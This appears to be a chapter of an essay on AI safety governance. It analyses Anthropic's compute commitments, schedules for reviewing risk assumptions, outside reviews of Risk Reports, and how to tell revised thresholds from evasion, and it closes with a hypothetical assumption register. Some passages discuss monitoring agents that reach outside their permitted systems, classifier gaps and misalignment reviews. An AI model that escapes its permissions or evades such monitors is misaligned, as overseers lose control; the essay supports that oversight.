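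### Money that commits years ahead

While Anthropic was adding gates to its research, it was signing contracts for computing power with very few gates. Its draft prospectus put planned spending at no less than $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the main contracts.

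| Supplier | Amount | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for leased equipment | About $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google, to 2033 | $111.1 billion | None for low use: Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon, to 2036 | $110 billion | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| xAI, to 2029 | Up to $84.5 billion | Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice |

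The first four add up to about $414 billion, which accounts for the 80 percent. The total has since grown to $895.4 billion for the years to 2045, according to an updated prospectus reported by Fortune and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

There is a serious argument for committing so early. Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to be the main limit on AI, so a company that waits for more evidence may find none left to buy. In the staging calculation, this is the case where delay cuts the payoff so far that the pilot isn't worth running. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. But if capabilities double every four months, they grow 8- to 23-fold in that time.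 The company is therefore buying chips for models whose risks it can't yet assess.

These contracts could make every later gate harder to keep closed. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized, so it needs to keep growing to pay its bills. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to hold back new models for a year.

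A pause in training would probably cost less than these figures, because Anthropic can put the chips to other uses. It draws on the same pool of computing power for training, research and customers, and has had more demand than it could serve. During a six-week delay, it can sell the spare capacity or give it to safety researchers. A long halt to new releases would hurt the company much more, since customers might leave for a rival's newer model.

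Developers could set conditions for each stage of spending as well. They could secure land and electricity early, as London's planners do with riverside land, and order the chips later. They could also favour equipment that other companies would want to take over. An analyst quoted by UA.News thinks that Google's specialised chips would be harder to lease out than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

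The simplest gate is a right to cancel, like the one in the xAI contract. Suppliers will charge for it, and a developer can use the staging calculation to decide how much to pay. Suppose cancellation rights add $5 billion to the price of a $100 billion contract, and using them would save $80 billion. They are worth buying if the developer thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that it will want to stop. A company whose chief executive has promised to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely should at least estimate that probability before signing its next contract.

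## Reviewing assumptions on a schedule

A developer that estimates today how likely it is to cancel a ten-year contract will need a new estimate long before the contract ends. Every part of a trigger also goes out of date. Regular tests only update an indicator's reading, so in a review, people check whether the assumption is still credible and whether the indicator, threshold and action still suit it.

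Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, shows why scheduled reviews are worth doing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so the February report had presumably relied on filters that weren't fully working.

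### How often

If nobody looks at an assumption between reviews, a warning can go unread for a whole interval. The developer still has to decide what to do and then do it, so

longest safe interval = warning time − time to decide − time to act

If a developer gets nine months' warning and needs one month to decide and five to act, its reviews can be at most three months apart. Reviewing every eight months could leave only one month for six months' work, even though the interval is shorter than the warning time. If deciding and acting take at least as long as the warning time, no schedule will help and the developer has to act now. Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

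Reviewing more often can also lower the quality of each review, which was Anthropic's reason for extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six in 2024. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

A short calculation shows when that reason is good enough. Suppose reviews are R months apart and each has a chance q of noticing that an assumption has failed. On average the first review comes R/2 months after the failure, and each miss adds R months:

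average delay = R × (1/q − 1/2)

If each review has a 60 percent chance of noticing a failed assumption, six-monthly reviews take 7 months on average to notice it, and quarterly reviews take 3.5. Quarterly reviews would be slower only if haste cut their chance of noticing below about 35 percent. Anthropic's lapses make some loss of quality believable, but its account includes no estimate of the size of that loss. A developer can also avoid choosing between frequent and thorough reviews by checking each assumption briefly every month and thoroughly every six months.

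The main developers mix calendar dates with events. Effective compute, in the table, combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.

| Arrangement | On a schedule | After an event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full assessment after six months of improvements to trained models | Or after effective compute grows fourfold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one |
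| OpenAI | Review of its Preparedness Framework at least once a year (April 2025 version) | Safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release |
| Google DeepMind's first framework, May 2024 | Tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress | Tests after effective compute grows sixfold |

OpenAI's yearly review is the least frequent of these, though the company reviews individual models more often. Reviewers can confirm that a model is safe enough to release without asking whether the company's other assumptions, such as those about its rivals, still hold.

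Even on Anthropic's schedule, the latest full account of the company can be seven months old. Its current policy allows a Risk Report to describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and allows six months between reports. If capabilities double every four months, they more than triple in seven months.

### When to hold an extra review

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that METR learned about. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. So at least two of them finished after July 15, and the next full report isn't due until mid-February 2027.

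Anthropic does promise to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. This rule is useful, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so a developer that is slow to decide has more time before it must publish.

An automatic rule would avoid this. For example, a developer could require a review within 14 days if an indicator grows as much in one interval as the plan expected in two. If the plan expected a score to double every four months and readings are quarterly, the score would have to nearly triple between readings to trigger a review.

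The reviewer then has to find out what caused the jump. Zvi reports that over about six weeks in autumn 2026, estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. The last part of that rise, from about 1.7, came from including more internal models in the data, so it didn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up again during those weeks.

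Changes to the plan itself, such as replacing human code reviewers with an AI system, should also prompt a review. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe, and whether people can monitor the results, before using them in training.

### A reviewer who doesn't own the plan

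The person who wrote a plan knows it best but has the most to lose if it changes, so they should supply the evidence and someone else should decide whether the assumption still holds. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that forecasts of an organisation's future should come from institutions independent of it.

Anthropic's policy sets fairly good terms for outside review. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the staff who work on the review must have no close personal ties there. The organisation receives the report with almost no redactions, has 30 days to comment, and must judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. It can publish whatever it likes except confidential information.

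But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI R&D, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

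The first condition became harder to interpret in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of models it still expects to build. The next Risk Report might therefore cover no model that meets the condition. But another passage in the same policy commits Anthropic, once it meets the threshold, to having at least one disinterested outside reviewer for Risk Reports on the resulting safety work. That passage seems the better guide, and the trustees could settle the matter by requesting a review now.

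METR has so far reviewed parts of both Risk Reports, on varying terms. After the first, in May, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. An outside review can therefore lead to changes in the report itself.

METR saw far less data for the misalignment section of the August report than for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR did have to accept redactions for automated research.

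The two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it, both more than twice the 30 days that Anthropic's policy allows for a required review. If an assumption needs a review every three months, a verdict that takes 83 days arrives when the next review is almost due. An evaluator already working inside the company could start before the report is finished.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model may well find gaps in an argument, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer when the question is whether models like it can be trusted.

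### Assumptions that expire

Most organisations keep an assumption until somebody argues successfully against it. Britain's Ten Year Rule went further by assuming there would be no major war for ten years and, from 1928, restarting the ten years every day. An assumption with an expiry date instead lapses unless its owner makes a case for keeping it.

The case for renewing an assumption can be one page long. In it, the owner should give evidence collected since the last review, the best argument against the assumption, and a prediction for the next review. The reviewer accepts or refuses the case in writing. A case that only repeats the previous one should count as refused.

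If the whole plan had to stop whenever an assumption lapsed, the reviewer would be under pressure to renew almost any assumption. A milder rule would bar only new commitments that rely on a lapsed assumption. For example, if a developer could no longer show that human reviewers catch serious faults, its agents would keep their current permissions until the trigger fired, but they couldn't get new ones.

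The prediction helps because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected what happened. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it studied Anthropic. Because Greenblatt gave a range, others can see how far METR's finding departs from it, whereas someone who had expected only "some acceleration" could claim to have been right.

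### How the AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project is unusually open about revising its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Early in 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, on quantitative measures, progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The result was awkward to publish because the group had become well known for the scenario.

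In the group's next update, for the first quarter of 2026, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, instead moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is, roughly, an AI system that could replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. One reason the group gave was faster growth in METR's time horizons, which it now thought were doubling about every four months. In November Zvi judged that METR's findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of the original scenario.

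These revisions let readers see the old date, the new date, who changed it and why, so if growth in time horizons slows again, they will know which part of the argument has weakened. The revisions don't show that the group forecasts well, because a median that moves by about a year and a half in one update could easily move back.

A shift this large in the forecast median can put a developer's safeguards behind schedule. A safeguard due at the end of 2029 would have been roughly on time under the old median and about 18 months late under the new one. A company that reviewed its timing assumption once a year might not have noticed the change for most of a year. The forecast doesn't include guidance on how to respond, so someone at the company has to be responsible for the assumption and check it against each update.

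### Telling learning from evasion

Reviews should change some thresholds, but a developer can also use a review to change a threshold just to avoid a burdensome action. For any change, outsiders can ask whether the developer made it before the indicator came near the threshold, published the reason, and kept the old version available, and whether anyone independent agreed.

| Anthropic's change | Made early? | Public reason? | Old version kept? | Independent agreement? |
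|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between assessments, October 2024 | No, a round had just overrun | Yes | Yes | None on record |
| Pause pledge withdrawn, February 2026 | Partly: leaders thought they might reach the relevant capabilities within two years | Yes | Yes | Partly, and only afterwards, from Williams and Freund |
| Stricter test for automated AI R&D, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | None on record |

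Anthropic does well on the two questions that are least demanding for it. It publishes earlier versions of its policy, some with the changes marked, and archives former safety goals with their original wording and target dates. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, and outsiders can check this against the archive.

The July 2026 change, which made the threshold harder to reach, has the most suspicious timing. It took effect on July 8, and METR thinks the models Anthropic had on July 15 may plausibly have crossed the threshold. But four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the stricter version, so if the company was trying to avoid the threshold, the change didn't help it for long. The timing could also be innocent, because people often notice a definition's flaws only when they have to apply it to a real case.

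Timing alone therefore can't settle the question. A better safeguard is to apply both versions for one review period and publish both results. If the results agree, the change has done no immediate harm, but if they differ, an independent reviewer should decide which one counts. Anthropic's August report has a section on changes to its thresholds since the previous report, which would be a natural place for the comparison.

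A public reason also has to be somewhere people will find it. Zinner found Anthropic's November announcement in an amended share prospectus, but found no separate one in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The amendment also dropped an earlier sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Readers can find the deletion by comparing the filings, but few will. A one-line entry in the policy's changelog would have been enough to make the change easy to find.

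Raising a threshold should require more proof than lowering one. A developer that lowers a threshold so that it will act sooner gains little by cheating, so a written reason is probably enough. A change that raises a threshold should have to pass all four tests.

### A register and one review

The register below is for a hypothetical developer whose best model has a five-hour time horizon. Its figures come from the worked examples in earlier sections. An outside evaluator leads the reviews, and each entry expires on its review date unless the evaluator approves its renewal.

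| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Person responsible | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers catch serious faults in code that agents write | Share of planted faults found in a monthly blind test | Below 90 percent in two tests running | Agents lose permission to change training code within seven days | Head of research infrastructure | April 12 |
| A nine-month safeguard project will finish before models reach a 160-hour time horizon, with horizons doubling every four months | Best model's time horizon, tested every three months | 20 hours | Staff the project fully at once | Head of safeguards | April 12 |
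| AI isn't close to doubling the company's rate of progress | Growth of its capability index compared with the earlier rate | 1.5 times | Convince the evaluator within 30 days that progress hasn't doubled, or wait 60 days before any new model helps build the next | Chief scientist | February 12, then monthly |
| The company has no clear lead, so a rival could overtake it if it slowed down alone | Estimated lead over the nearest rival, with a standard error of 3 months | 4.9 months (95 percent confidence of being ahead) | Delay the next large training run by six weeks | Chief executive | April 12 |
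| Agents stay within the systems they have permission to use | Confirmed cases of an agent reaching an outside system | One | Stop all agents with the same access within 24 hours until the evaluator has reviewed the fix | Head of security | April 12, or within 14 days of a case |

By April 12 no trigger has fired, and the evaluator renews three entries without changing them. Reviewers found 93 percent of the planted faults in the latest test, and the capability index is growing at 1.2 times its earlier rate. The company's monitors have recorded no agent reaching an outside system, and that record is credible because they caught 19 of the 20 harmless incidents that the evaluator planted.

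The head of safeguards asks for a higher threshold in the second entry because a small team started the project early, and she thinks it has done four of the nine months' work. With five months left and three months between tests, the threshold would be 160 / 2^((5 + 3)/4), or 40 hours. The evaluator inspects the work and credits the team with three months, which leaves six and gives a threshold of 34 hours.

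This change relaxes a trigger, so it has to pass all four tests. The best model's time horizon is now 8 hours, and at the expected growth rate it wouldn't reach the old threshold for another five months. The company publishes the calculation and keeps the January entry, and the evaluator has agreed to the new figure. If the project is delayed, the threshold comes down again at the next review.

The fourth entry changes because the evidence has improved. In January the company used a rival's public models to estimate that it led by 3 months. The rival has since let the same evaluator test its unreleased models, which halves the standard error to 1.5 months. The company can now be 95 percent confident that it leads if its estimate is at least 2.5 months. The new estimate is still 3 months, so the trigger fires on the day of the review.

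The chief executive asks to keep the old figure until July, since the company's lead hasn't grown. The evaluator refuses because the company promised to delay when it was 95 percent confident of being ahead, and that standard hasn't changed since January.

| Entry | January | April | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard project | 20 hours | 34 hours | Three months of the work are done | No action yet; next review July 12 |
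| Lead over the nearest rival | 4.9 months | 2.5 months | Better tests halved the standard error | Six-week delay; next review May 24, before training starts |
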